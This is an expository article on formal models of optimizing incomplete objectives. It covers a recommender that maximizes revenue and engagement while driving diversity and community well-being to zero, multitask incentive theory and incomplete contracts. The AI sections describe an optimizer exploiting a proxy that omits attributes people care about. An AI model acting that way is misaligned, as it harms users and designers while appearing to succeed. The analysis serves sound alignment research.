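# Formal models of optimizing objectives that omit some of the attributes people care about

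## Objectives, attributes and what gets left out

An objective is incomplete when it leaves out something the person who set it cares about. Most of the objectives people work to are incomplete. The philosopher Sven Neth gives everyday examples in *Against Proxy Optimization*: people care about education but measure test scores, care about health but count steps, and care about welfare but track GDP. Economists began to model the problem mathematically in the 1980s and 1990s because it helped explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage and why firms own the assets they do. Computer scientists later studied it in AI systems, which typically search for whatever behavior scores well on a stated function, even if that function omits something its designers care about.

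Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine the designers of a content recommender, software that ranks videos, articles or posts for each user of a platform. The designers value four things: ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement (whether their interactions mean anything to them), the diversity of the content, and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure through watch-time and clicks, engagement quality and diversity take more effort, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers chose to include only revenue and engagement quality in the system's objective, although diversity would have taken about as much effort to measure as engagement quality. The example uses no data from a platform. For the claim that real recommenders cause harm in this way, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rely on other researchers, who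 link engagement-based ranking to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarization.

### The parts of the model

Each of the four things the designers value is an *attribute*, meaning one aspect of the world that people care about. The value of attribute i is written sᵢ, and a list of the values of all the attributes describes a state of the world. Attributes can be of very different kinds. Neth points out that one might be the well-being of a particular person and another the amount of beauty there is.

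*True utility*, U, is the function that assigns each whole state a number for how good it is, taking every attribute into account. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that U rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay fixed. An attribute is therefore always something people want more of, so a harm such as pollution has to be represented by its opposite, clean air. U can stand for moral, aesthetic or prudential value, and nobody needs to be able to write it down. Its units are arbitrary, and Neth notes that stretching or shifting the scale changes nothing that matters. The model does require some correct way to trade one attribute against another, which is a strong assumption when the attributes are the interests of different people.

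The *proxy objective* is the function that the system optimizes in place of true utility. In the recommender, it depends only on revenue and engagement quality. Diversity and well-being are *omitted attributes* because they affect true utility but not the proxy. Neth calls this kind of proxy a subset proxy. He distinguishes it from a proxy that covers every attribute with the wrong weights, and from one that tracks a different quantity that tends to correlate with what people value.

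Economists call the party that sets an objective the *principal* and the party that acts on it the *agent*. The usual pair is an employer and an employee, as in the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), a plain-language account of the economics prize that Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström shared. For the recommender, the designers are the principal and the ranking system is the agent. An employee has interests of their own, which the employer has to pay them to set aside, whereas a machine has only the goal its designers gave it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, accept that the relationship between designers and machine is cooperative in principle. But they argue that the machine's goal is the *stated* reward, so an unintended conflict of interest arises once that reward differs from what the designers value.

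The models represent limited resources with a *feasible set* of states that the agent can reach. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define this set by putting an upper limit on a cost function that increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a *floor*, bᵢ, the lowest value it can take. The later results depend mainly on the cost function. While there are resources to spare, an agent can raise revenue without lowering diversity. Once it has used them all, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

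The *first-best* is the best feasible state by true utility. The term comes from economics, where the calculation also includes what the agent gives up. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) subtracts the agent's cost and the cost of the risk the agent bears from the principal's benefit. Principal and agent can reach the first-best if, for instance, the principal can verify what the agent chose to do. When the principal cannot, the outcome is usually worse, and much of contract theory studies the size of that loss.

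### Four attributes and a budget of 100

For the recommender, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make true utility the plain sum of the four attributes, and they cap the sum of the squares at 100. The cap stands for users' finite attention and the finite space on a screen:

U = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄, with s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² ≤ 100

Here s₁ is revenue, s₂ is engagement quality, s₃ is diversity and s₄ is community well-being. Because the attributes are squared, each additional unit of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget, and raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15.

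Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start their system from a chronological or random ranking, in which diversity and well-being are high, but they give no starting numbers. The numbers that follow are an illustration and do not come from their paper. Put every floor at zero, and start at (1, 1, 7, 7). That state exhausts the budget, since 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100, and its true utility is 16. (Floors at zero also keep the cost function honest. A square grows with the number inside it only when that number is positive, and the model requires cost to rise with every attribute.)

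The first-best is (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility is 20. Lowering an attribute at 7 by a tiny amount frees enough budget to raise an attribute at 1 by seven times that amount. Because all four attributes count equally, trades like this increase utility until the attributes are equal.

Suppose an agent maximizes the proxy s₁ + s₂ by raising revenue and quality at the same rate, using budget taken equally from diversity and well-being.

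| Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | Proxy objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40) | 6 | 18.81 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.48 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

For the first half of the path, true utility rises with the proxy. The agent then passes straight through the first-best, because its objective counts gains in revenue and quality but not losses in the other attributes. At (5, 5, 5, 5), giving up a unit of diversity yields one unit of revenue. By (7, 7, 1, 1) it yields only a seventh of a unit, and all the earlier improvement in true utility has been lost. The agent continues because the proxy can still rise slightly, and the last 0.14 of proxy lowers true utility by 1.86. A designer who watched only the proxy would have seen it rise at every step.

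The even-handed path in the table was chosen for convenience. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the agent as a black box that must stay within the feasible set and eventually maximize the proxy, but can take any route. A different route could miss the first-best or make true utility fall from the start. All permitted routes end at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), because that is the only feasible state that maximizes s₁ + s₂.

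Two other features of the set-up matter more, and the first is the starting point. True utility ends below where it began because (1, 1, 7, 7) was already a fairly good state. Had the system begun at (1, 1, 5, 5), with some of the budget unspent and a utility of 12, the same agent would have reached the same final state and left the designers better off by 2.14. Neth makes this point with a world of two attributes, happiness and beauty, in which the proxy covers only happiness and true utility ends at about 4.25. That is a loss for people who started with 3 of each and a small gain for people who started with 2 of each. Either way they end up short of the first-best, which is worth about 6.6 in Neth's example.

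The final true utility also depends on how many attributes the proxy includes. With equal weights and a budget of 100, an agent that maximizes the sum of k attributes ends at a true utility of 10√k, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.14 for two and 17.32 for three. If the designers had included diversity as a third attribute, true utility would therefore have ended above its starting value of 16, with community well-being at zero. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether the plain sum describes what they wanted. Many people would say that no amount of revenue makes up for a ruined community, and a sum cannot represent that view.

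Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, stated the general idea informally in a remark quoted by Neth: when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". "Often" is a fair qualifier because the four-attribute example assumes a cost function that makes every attribute trade off against every other, and an agent that never gets tired or meets an obstacle.

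### Where the models come from

Economists and computer scientists have approached incomplete objectives with different questions in mind, and it helps to keep the questions apart.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied how strongly a principal should reward measurable work when an agent has several duties and only some can be usefully measured. The agent is paid a fixed sum plus a rate multiplied by the measured result, and that rate is the *incentive strength*. Earlier theory had trouble explaining why so many employment contracts have no such rate, even where good output measures exist. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that when duties compete for the same time and attention, a high rate for one draws effort away from the others, so the best rate may be low or zero.

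A different tradition asks who decides what a contract does not cover. An *incomplete contract* leaves unsettled what should happen in some circumstances that matter, and nearly all real contracts are incomplete. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls that he and Sanford Grossman arrived in 1983 at the question "who has the right to decide about the missing things?" They concluded that ownership consists of this right. If a power plant's contract with a coal mine does not specify how much ash the coal may contain, the mine's owner decides. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the idea to AI by treating a reward function as a contract with a machine. They argue that gaps in it are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

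Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study the eventual outcome when an agent optimizes a partial objective without limit. Their theorems extend the recommender example to a class of utility and cost functions. If the optimization converges to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. Under some further conditions, true utility also ends up below any given level if the floors are low enough.

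The economic models differ from this last one in who controls the optimization pressure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's principal knows what each kind of effort is worth, can work out how the agent will respond to pay, and sets the strength of incentives accordingly. If strong incentives would ruin the unmeasured work, the principal does not offer them. Poor measurement then causes a real but bounded loss, because incentives are weaker and some useful effort is never made.

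In the basic version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the principal chooses which attributes go into the proxy and what shape it has, and the agent then increases the proxy until it reaches its maximum. The principal cannot change the agent's behavior by scaling down the reward. The function s₁ + s₂ and one tenth of that function have their maximum at the same state, so an agent with nothing else to weigh against the proxy ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) in both cases. Lower pay does change what a worker does, because the worker weighs the pay against the effort of earning it.

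The two models also differ in what the agent does without incentives. In several of their results, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point and, if no duty pays better than another, will divide that effort as the principal asks. This is why people in their model do some work for a fixed wage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot has "no inherent connection to the human's utility function", so without a reward it would have no reason to look after diversity or well-being, or to do anything else.

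Which picture better fits an AI system depends partly on how its operators run it. A company that inspects its recommender every month and rewrites the objective when something looks wrong has much of the economic principal's control, although it has to notice the problem first. A system whose owners leave it to pursue a fixed target with ample computing power is much closer to the unlimited optimizer.

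## Why paying for measured work draws effort from unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom opened their 1991 paper with a dispute then under way over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected the bonuses to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of the narrow skills that standardized tests cover, and preferred a fixed salary. In the paper's model, the opponents can be right even if teachers respond strongly to money and the tests are accurate.

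### The model step by step

An agent divides effort among several tasks, or several aspects of one task. The list t = (t₁, …, tₙ) gives the amount of effort spent on each. For a teacher, t₁ could be effort on basic skills and t₂ effort on higher-order thinking. This effort brings the principal (here, the school) a benefit B(t) and costs the agent C(t). Each additional unit of effort adds less benefit and more cost than the one before.

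The school cannot write effort into a contract because it sees only a noisy measure of the effort on each task, xᵢ = tᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a random error that averages zero. The matrix Σ has the variance of each error, σᵢ², on its diagonal, and its other entries are the covariances, which measure whether errors tend to move together. A task that nobody can measure has an infinite σᵢ².

Pay is linear in the measures:

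pay = α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ + β

Each αᵢ is a pay rate, the incentive strength for task i, and β is a fixed sum. Luck enters the measures and therefore the pay, and the agent dislikes this. With r for the agent's risk aversion, the uncertain pay is worth as much to the agent as this certain sum:

αᵀt + β − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

Here αᵀt means α₁t₁ + … + αₙtₙ, so the first two terms are expected pay and the third is the cost of the work. The variance of the pay is αᵀΣα, so the last term is the amount of expected pay the agent would give up to avoid the risk.

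The agent chooses the efforts that maximize this sum. On each task i, the agent works until the marginal cost of effort, Cᵢ(t), equals the pay for one more unit, αᵢ.

The principal chooses the rates. Since β only moves money between the two parties, the principal can aim for the largest joint surplus, B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα, and divide it afterwards. Suppose the principal raises the rates slightly. An extra unit of effort on task i is worth Bᵢ to the principal and costs the agent Cᵢ, which equals αᵢ, so the gain is Bᵢ − αᵢ. How much extra effort the agent supplies depends on a matrix [Cᵢⱼ]. Each of its entries is the amount by which more effort on task j raises the marginal cost of effort on task i, and its inverse converts a change in pay rates into a change in efforts. The extra risk costs rΣα. At the best rates the gain and the cost balance:

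[Cᵢⱼ]⁻¹(B′ − α) = rΣα

where B′ is the list of marginal benefits (B₁, …, Bₙ). Solving for α gives the paper's formula:

α = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹ B′

The identity matrix I plays the part of the number 1. If the agent did not mind risk, or if the measures had no error, the second term in the bracket would vanish and every task would pay its full marginal value. If the tasks do not affect each other's cost and the errors are unrelated, the formula splits into one equation per task, αᵢ = Bᵢ / (1 + rCᵢᵢσᵢ²). The rate for a task then falls with risk aversion, with noise and with Cᵢᵢ. (A large Cᵢᵢ means that effort on the task quickly becomes expensive, so the agent barely responds to a higher rate and there is little point in adding the risk.)

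Otherwise the rates depend on one another. Two tasks are *substitutes in production* if effort on one raises the agent's cost of effort on the other, and *complements* if it lowers that cost. The formula includes only these interactions in the agent's cost, so it leaves out, for example, that a school may value reasoning more in students who already read well.

The assumptions that pay is linear in measured results and that the agent chooses all efforts once, at the start, look arbitrary. Holmstrom and Milgrom had justified them together in 1987 by showing that if the agent can instead adjust effort continuously while watching the results accumulate, the best contract is still linear in the final result and the agent works at a steady pace. They consider the model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and admit to stretching it beyond that.

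### A task that nobody can measure

Now suppose the school can test basic skills but has no way to test higher-order thinking. The general formula reduces to a single pay rate:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Unmeasured work earns nothing, so the teacher does it only until one more unit would be a burden. With an extra unit of drill, the teacher reaches that point sooner and cuts back on higher-order thinking by C₁₂/C₂₂. The numerator is therefore the value of an extra unit of drill minus the value of the higher-order thinking it displaces.

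The denominator accounts for risk. The expression C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ is the rate at which drill becomes more burdensome for the teacher once they have adjusted their effort on the other task. It is low when the teacher can easily make room for drill by dropping something else.

Suppose a unit of effort on basic skills is worth 10, a unit on higher-order thinking is worth 8, and each unit spent on basic skills displaces half a unit of higher-order thinking. The numerator is then 10 − (0.5 × 8) = 6. With an exact test, the denominator is 1 and the best rate is 6, compared with 10 if there were no displacement. If noise in the test raises the denominator to 2, the best rate is 3. If each unit spent on basic skills displaced one and a quarter units of higher-order thinking, the numerator and the best rate would both be zero, however accurate the test.

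With still more displacement, the formula gives a negative rate, meaning the school would fine teachers for good scores. That cannot work if teachers can lower the scores with no loss to themselves, and the best feasible rate is then zero. When the tasks are complements, C₁₂ is negative and the formula gives a higher rate, because rewarding basic skills also increases the other teaching.

The argument requires teachers to do some higher-order teaching without incentive pay for it. Models with one task usually assume that nobody works without incentive pay, which is harmless because unpaid effort does not affect the answer. With several tasks, the assumption matters because a strong bonus for measured work eliminates the unpaid effort on unmeasured work.

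The formula thus gives two separate reasons for weak incentives, noise in the denominator and displacement in the numerator. If noise holds pay rates down because agents dislike risk, firms in more uncertain businesses should offer weaker incentives, but according to *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), empirical research had not convincingly found that pattern. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that risk aversion "is not essential" to their analysis, because a principal who cannot observe the full benefit has a problem even with an agent who is indifferent to risk.

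### When a fixed wage beats any bonus

Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest case is a homeowner who hires a contractor to remodel a house. Delays are frequent and can be very disruptive, yet homeowners rarely write incentives for timely completion into their contracts, while clients in commercial construction commonly do. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to what each client can check. Commercial construction is more standardized, so its buyers can specify and monitor quality. A homeowner also wants courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, and cannot measure any of them.

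In the model, the contractor has one supply of attention to divide, and the cost of supplying it depends only on the total, so an hour spent on care is as tiring as an hour spent on speed. The contractor will supply a certain total without any incentive, and will split it as the homeowner asks if neither use pays better. The unmeasured work is an *essential attribute*, meaning that if the contractor gives it no attention, the job is worth nothing to the homeowner, no matter how quickly it is finished.

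If the homeowner offers even a tiny bonus for speed, only time spent on speed earns extra money, so the contractor puts every hour into speed and the job is worth nothing. A penalty for speed would push all the contractor's attention to care, which is also worse than a sensible split. With a fixed wage, the contractor divides the time as the homeowner prefers, so the best contract has no incentive pay, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

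The result is this extreme because the two uses of attention are perfect substitutes. If some care took less effort than the last hour of speed, a small bonus would displace only a little care. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a more ordinary explanation for the missing clauses. Homeowners often change the design during the work, and each change would void the deadline.

The same reasoning applies to other workplaces. Piece rates, which pay workers per item produced, are relatively rare in manufacturing, and firms that use them often monitor quality closely. When people divide their time between their own projects and a team project where nobody can tell who contributed what, a bonus for the individual projects risks drawing effort away from the team project.

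### Protecting unmeasured work without changing the bonus

A principal can protect unmeasured work by weakening the bonus, but the measured work then gets less effort too. The principal can also change who owns the assets, what else the agent may do, and which tasks are grouped into one job.

Ownership matters because the condition of an asset is hard to measure. Most accounting systems write assets down on a fixed schedule based on their original cost, whatever state they are in. Consider a worker who both produces goods and looks after a machine. If the firm owns the machine, a bonus for output leads the worker to neglect it, so the best employment contract pays a fixed wage. If the worker owns the machine, the worker already gains from keeping it in good condition, and without a strong reward for output would spend too much time on upkeep. An independent contractor who owns the tools should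 therefore face strong incentives, and an employee who uses the firm's tools should face weak ones. (With a more general cost function, the employee's bonus need not be exactly zero, but it is always smaller than the contractor's.)

Whether employment or contracting is better depends on risk. If output were measured without error and asset values were predictable, the contractor could keep the whole return on both tasks, and the outcome would be first-best. Employment is more attractive when asset values are more volatile, output is measured less precisely, or the agent is more averse to risk.

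Fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants around 1990 and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. The restaurants were otherwise nearly identical. This difference in incentives fits the model, since only the franchisee owns the long-run value of the business.

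The second tool is to limit outside activities. Many offices ban personal phone calls during working hours, partly because a ban is easier to enforce than a rule that calls may take up no more than 2% of the day. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer decides which private activities to ban by comparing the average return on the time the employee would spend on the activity with what the same time would produce in the job.

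Whether a firm should ban an employee's sideline can depend on the commission it pays. In a hypothetical case, an hour of the job is worth $50 to the firm and earns the employee a $20 commission. The sideline brings the employee $60 an hour at first, and this return falls steadily with more hours. The employee works on the sideline until another hour would bring in only $20, which happens after three hours. Those hours earn $120 in total but would have produced $150 in the job, so the firm should ban the sideline, even though its first hour is worth more than an hour of the job. With a commission above $40, the employee would stop before an hour and a half, the sideline would earn more than $50 an hour on average, and a ban would reduce total value.

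Workers with weak incentives therefore need more rules than workers with strong ones. For example, a salesperson on commission can have a looser schedule than an official on a fixed salary. On this account, the rigid rules of a bureaucracy are a reasonable response to work that nobody can measure well. The model also implies that an employer may ban a more valuable private activity and allow a less valuable one, if people would be tempted to overdo the more valuable one.

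The best evidence for these two tools comes from a study of electronics firms by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein, which Holmstrom and Milgrom cite. Many of the firms employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent representatives in others. The best predictor of this choice was how hard managers found it to measure an individual's sales, and firms were more likely to use employees where measurement was harder. Both the ownership argument and the argument about limits predict this pattern, so the study can't be used to choose between them. The ownership argument predicts it because a salesperson builds up customer goodwill that belongs to the firm, and the argument about limits predicts it because an employer can stop its staff from selling other manufacturers' products.

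Job design is the third tool. The model has two equally able workers and many small tasks, some easy to measure and some hard. Each task should have one person responsible for it, because sharing responsibility exposes both workers to the luck in the result. The principal should then give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other. The first worker can have strong incentives because that job has no unmeasured work to neglect. The second has weaker incentives and works less hard. In a school, this would mean one teacher for basic skills and another for higher-order thinking.

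This result assumes that a principal can split work however it likes. That isn't always possible, since a factory worker who makes an item quickly also determines how well it is made. Holmstrom and Milgrom call their treatment of how firms construct jobs a caricature. Still, the recommendation is useful where tasks can be separated.

### Measuring the distortion in a measure

Real performance measures usually overcount some things and undercount others, rather than fully measuring a task or omitting it. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) describes any performance measure by two quantities, its distortion and the risk it imposes on the agent. Gibbons and Kaplan credit the basic model to a 1994 paper by the accounting researchers Feltham and Xie, and place it in the spirit of Holmstrom and Milgrom and of Baker's 1992 work.

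Let the true value of the agent's efforts be f·t = f₁t₁ + … + fₙtₙ, and let the measure be g·t = g₁t₁ + … + gₙtₙ. The list f contains what each unit of effort is worth, and g what each unit adds to the measure. Effort costs the agent ½|t|², half the sum of the squared efforts, and the agent does not mind risk. At a pay rate α the agent chooses tᵢ = αgᵢ, so the surplus, which is value minus the cost of effort, is

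α(f·g) − ½α²|g|²

The surplus is greatest at α = f·g/|g|², where it equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²). The first-best is tᵢ = fᵢ, where the surplus is ½|f|². Dividing the one by the other gives the share of the first-best surplus that the best pay rate captures:

(f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

where θ is the angle between f and g when they are drawn as arrows. If the measure points in the same direction as true value, the share is 1. If the two are at right angles, the measure is useless and the best pay rate is zero. The length of g does not matter, because the principal can make up for a weak measure with a higher rate. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, derives the squared version and credits the cosine itself to Baker.

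Suppose four tasks are equally valuable, f = (1, 1, 1, 1), and the measure covers only the first two, g = (1, 1, 0, 0). Since f·g = 2 and |g|² = 2, the surplus at pay rate α is 2α − α². In the first-best, the agent puts one unit of effort into each of the four tasks, and the surplus is 2.

| Pay rate | Effort on each measured task | Value produced | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
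| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | −3 |

The best rate is 1, which captures half of the first-best surplus, as cos²θ = ½ requires. Leaving two tasks out of the measure therefore costs the principal at most 1 if the pay rate is right. A rate of 2 yields nothing, and a rate of 3 loses 3. Paying too much is riskier than paying too little, because a rate below the best one never yields less than zero, while the loss from a rate above it grows with the square of the error and has no limit. In this model, the surplus always falls to zero at twice the best rate and is negative above it.

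A principal who takes the measure at face value might set the rate too high. This would do no damage in the previous example, because each unit of the measure is worth 1 and the best rate is also 1. But suppose there are two tasks, and the second raises the measure but is worth nothing, so that f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a real case of such a task. A geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was found in 1989 to have given her students answers to questions on statewide tests to improve her performance rating. The angle between f and g is the same as before, and the best rate again captures half of the first-best surplus, but that rate is now ½. If the principal paid 1 for each unit of the measure, the agent would do one unit of useful work and one unit of useless work, and the surplus would be zero.

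With a risk-averse agent, Budde shows that the surplus is the first-best surplus multiplied by cos²θ and by 1/(1 + rσ²/|g|²), which shrinks as the measure gets noisier. If rσ² is 2 in the four-task example, the best rate and the surplus both drop to ½. Misalignment and noise enter as separate factors, so a precise measure of the wrong thing can reduce the surplus as much as a noisy measure of the right thing.

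The cosine rule judges a measure by its resemblance to true value, but this is only a rough guide to the efforts the measure will produce, because the rule assumes that each task's cost is independent of the others. In an example from Budde, the tasks are complements, and a measure that the rule would score at one half captures three quarters of the first-best surplus. If the agent is risk-averse enough, the principal even prefers this distorted measure to an undistorted one with the same signal-to-noise ratio.

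The same assumption of independent costs leaves out the loss of effort on unmeasured work that worried critics of test-based pay. In the table, the two unmeasured tasks get no effort at any pay rate, so a higher rate takes nothing from them. At a rate of 3, the problem is that the agent does too much measured work and is exhausted.

### What carries over to AI systems

At a pay rate of 3, the agent in the table produces a value of 6 at a cost of 9, and that cost is the agent's own fatigue. A recommender does not get tired. Running it costs money, but the company that operates it pays that bill and can count it along with everything else it cares about. Without the private cost, the value in the table keeps rising with the pay rate and nobody loses anything. The original lesson about excessive incentives therefore does not carry over directly to AI. An AI system that optimizes a partial measure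 does harm only if the measured work takes something away from the unmeasured work or the measure rewards actions that do damage.

Risk aversion has no obvious counterpart either, because a ranking system, unlike a worker, does not need compensation for unpredictable rewards. Designers can train a system to avoid uncertain outcomes, but they choose that caution and do not have to compensate the system for it. With no risk aversion (r = 0), the formula for one measurable task becomes α₁ = B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. The adjustment for risk disappears but the adjustment for displaced work remains, just as a fixed wage was still best for the contractor who did not mind risk.

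Displacement carries over to a system because it requires only a limited resource, such as computing time, steps in which to finish a job, or places on a screen. If one use of the resource earns reward and another earns none, the system puts all of it into the first, as the contractor did with their hours. In the recommender example, the limited resource is the budget of 100.

Some of the remedies suit AI systems better than others. Lowering the pay rate has no effect on an optimizer that considers only the reward, so a designer would first have to give the system something to weigh the reward against. Bans seem more promising. Where an employer bans sidelines on company time, a designer would ban unwanted ways of raising the measure, which an AI system may well find. The designer can ban an action without being able to measure the harm it does. Separating jobs could also help. A platform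 could let one system maximize revenue in some places on the screen and leave the others to a human editor, so that revenue could not crowd out everything else. This would have the same limit as in a factory, because some attributes, such as the well-being of a community, depend on the whole screen.

All of these remedies require the principal to know which attributes need protecting. The school in the model cannot measure higher-order thinking, but it knows that this skill matters and roughly how much drill displaces it. A designer who has never thought of an attribute cannot choose a value of B₂ for it, so cannot apply the formula to protect it.

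## Contracts and reward functions that cannot mention everything

The homeowner in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example knew they wanted courtesy and careful work but could not measure either. Contracts also have gaps for reasons other than measurement, and who has the right to fill those gaps affects what people do beforehand.

### Why contracts have gaps

Some gaps in contracts are oversights. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but neither side means it to hold if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Nobody can list every such circumstance. Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli show in *Unforeseen Contingencies* that this difficulty can remain even when the parties can calculate what they expect to gain. If the ideal agreement depends on the details of the situation in a complicated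 enough way, no description the parties could write comes close to it.

Other gaps in a contract save money. Each clause takes time to draft, and a longer contract gives the parties more to dispute, so ignoring an unlikely event until it happens can be cheaper than writing a clause for it.

Contracts are also limited by what a court can check. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, point out that the parties may be unable to describe a situation in enough detail for an outsider to check later whether it occurred. A buyer and a seller may both know that the goods are shoddy, yet be unable to prove it in court. Economists call such a fact observable but not *verifiable*, and a court cannot enforce a clause that depends on it.

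People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose. They may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate then. One side may keep quiet about a risk because raising it would reveal something that weakens its position. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) found conditions under which a firm's owner and manager both prefer to limit what the owner can monitor, and so what their contract can depend on, because they know they could renegotiate it later.

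### Whoever owns the asset decides

Suppose a publisher hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book, and the book sells so well that the publisher wants more. If the contract has no provision for a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to do one. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, call the right to make that decision a residual right, as opposed to the specific rights that a contract lists.

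In their model, two firms sign a contract, and each manager then makes an investment that is worth most within this relationship, such as organizing the firm to suit the other's needs. Later, decisions come up that the contract did not cover. Each asset's owner could make these decisions alone, but the managers now know the options, so they always agree on the one that is efficient given their investments and split the gain from agreeing equally.

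The loss occurs earlier, when the managers invest. Each manager expects to receive what they would have had without an agreement, plus half the gain from agreeing. If Bᵢ is manager i's benefit and aᵢ is their investment, the manager invests up to the point where

½ (∂Bᵢ/∂aᵢ without agreement) + ½ (∂Bᵢ/∂aᵢ with agreement) = 0

In the first-best, the managers would put all the weight on the second term. Instead, they prepare partly for a breakdown in talks that never happens. Ownership matters because it determines what each manager would get if talks failed. If the decisions the contract doesn't cover matter greatly to firm 1 and hardly to firm 2, firm 1 should own both firms. If each firm's decisions mainly affect itself, the firms should stay separate.

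Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership narrowly, as the right to exclude others from an asset. Their example is a yacht whose one wealthy customer, a tycoon, would value a particular cuisine at 240. A chef can learn the cuisine for 100, but the parties can't write a long-term contract, so they must bargain after the chef has trained. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. A three-way split would give the chef only 80, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the others can replace the skipper, so the chef bargains only with the tycoon and gets half, 120, which makes the training worthwhile. The same is true if the chef owns the yacht.

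Now suppose the skipper can also spend 100 studying the history of the local islands, which adds another 240. Both of them invest only if the tycoon is the owner, although the tycoon invests nothing. In all these cases, the parties fill the gap in the contract well once they reach it, and the loss comes from useful investments that nobody makes.

### Could a clever contract make the gaps harmless?

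The theory assumes, somewhat awkwardly, that the parties cannot describe future decisions in a contract but can calculate what those decisions will be worth, which they must do to choose their investments sensibly. Grossman and Hart defend this by imagining a very large number of possible situations, each calling for a different service of similar value. A manager can then know what the right service will be worth without listing which service each situation requires.

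Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen contingencies and incomplete contracts*, replied that if the parties know the possible pay-offs, they can write the contract in terms of pay-offs and describe the service when the time comes. In an invented example, a second print run will be worth either 14 or 10 to the publisher, depending on how well the printer has prepared. Both parties will know which value is right, but a court will not. The contract requires the publisher to announce the value and pay that amount. If the publisher announces 10, the printer may challenge. The publisher must then pay a fine of 5 and may buy the run for 12. If the publisher buys, the printer receives both the price and the fine. If the publisher refuses, the printer also pays a fine of 5, and both fines go to a third party.

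If the run is worth 14 and the publisher announces 10, the printer will challenge and the publisher will buy at 12, ending up 3 worse off than if they had told the truth. If the run is worth 10, the publisher would refuse to buy at 12, so the printer does not challenge. The publisher therefore tells the truth, and the printer earns the full return on good preparation, whoever owns the press.

Maskin and Tirole proved a general result of this kind for parties who can commit not to renegotiate. They argued that it also holds with renegotiation if the parties are risk-averse. The result needs some technical conditions, which Maskin and Tirole believed most models of incomplete contracts satisfied. Maskin acknowledges in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that when these conditions fail, being unable to describe the future can matter.

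The scheme in the print-run example can fail if the parties can renegotiate. Suppose the run is worth 14, printing costs almost nothing, and the publisher has lied and faces the offer at 12. If the publisher refuses, no books get printed, and both sides would gain from a new deal, perhaps at 7. The publisher therefore does better by refusing than by buying. The printer foresees this and does not challenge, so the lie succeeds. *Complexity and Renegotiation* (Segal, 1999) proves a related result. When the parties cannot rule out renegotiation and only one of many possible trades will turn out to be worthwhile, the best long-term contract achieves less as the number of possible trades grows. In the limit, the parties do no better than with no advance contract.

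Hart and Moore answered the criticism in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to make the theory rigorous. In *Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Tirole still saw a tension between assuming that people are rational and assuming that they find contracts costly to write. Another reply is to assume that people are less rational. According to a textbook chapter from the Japanese publisher Yuhikaku, nobody sees Maskin and Tirole's mechanisms in the real economy, and Hart later turned to behavioral assumptions. Under these assumptions, people judge what they receive against what the contract led them to expect, and a seller who feels cheated by the price may deliberately supply worse goods.

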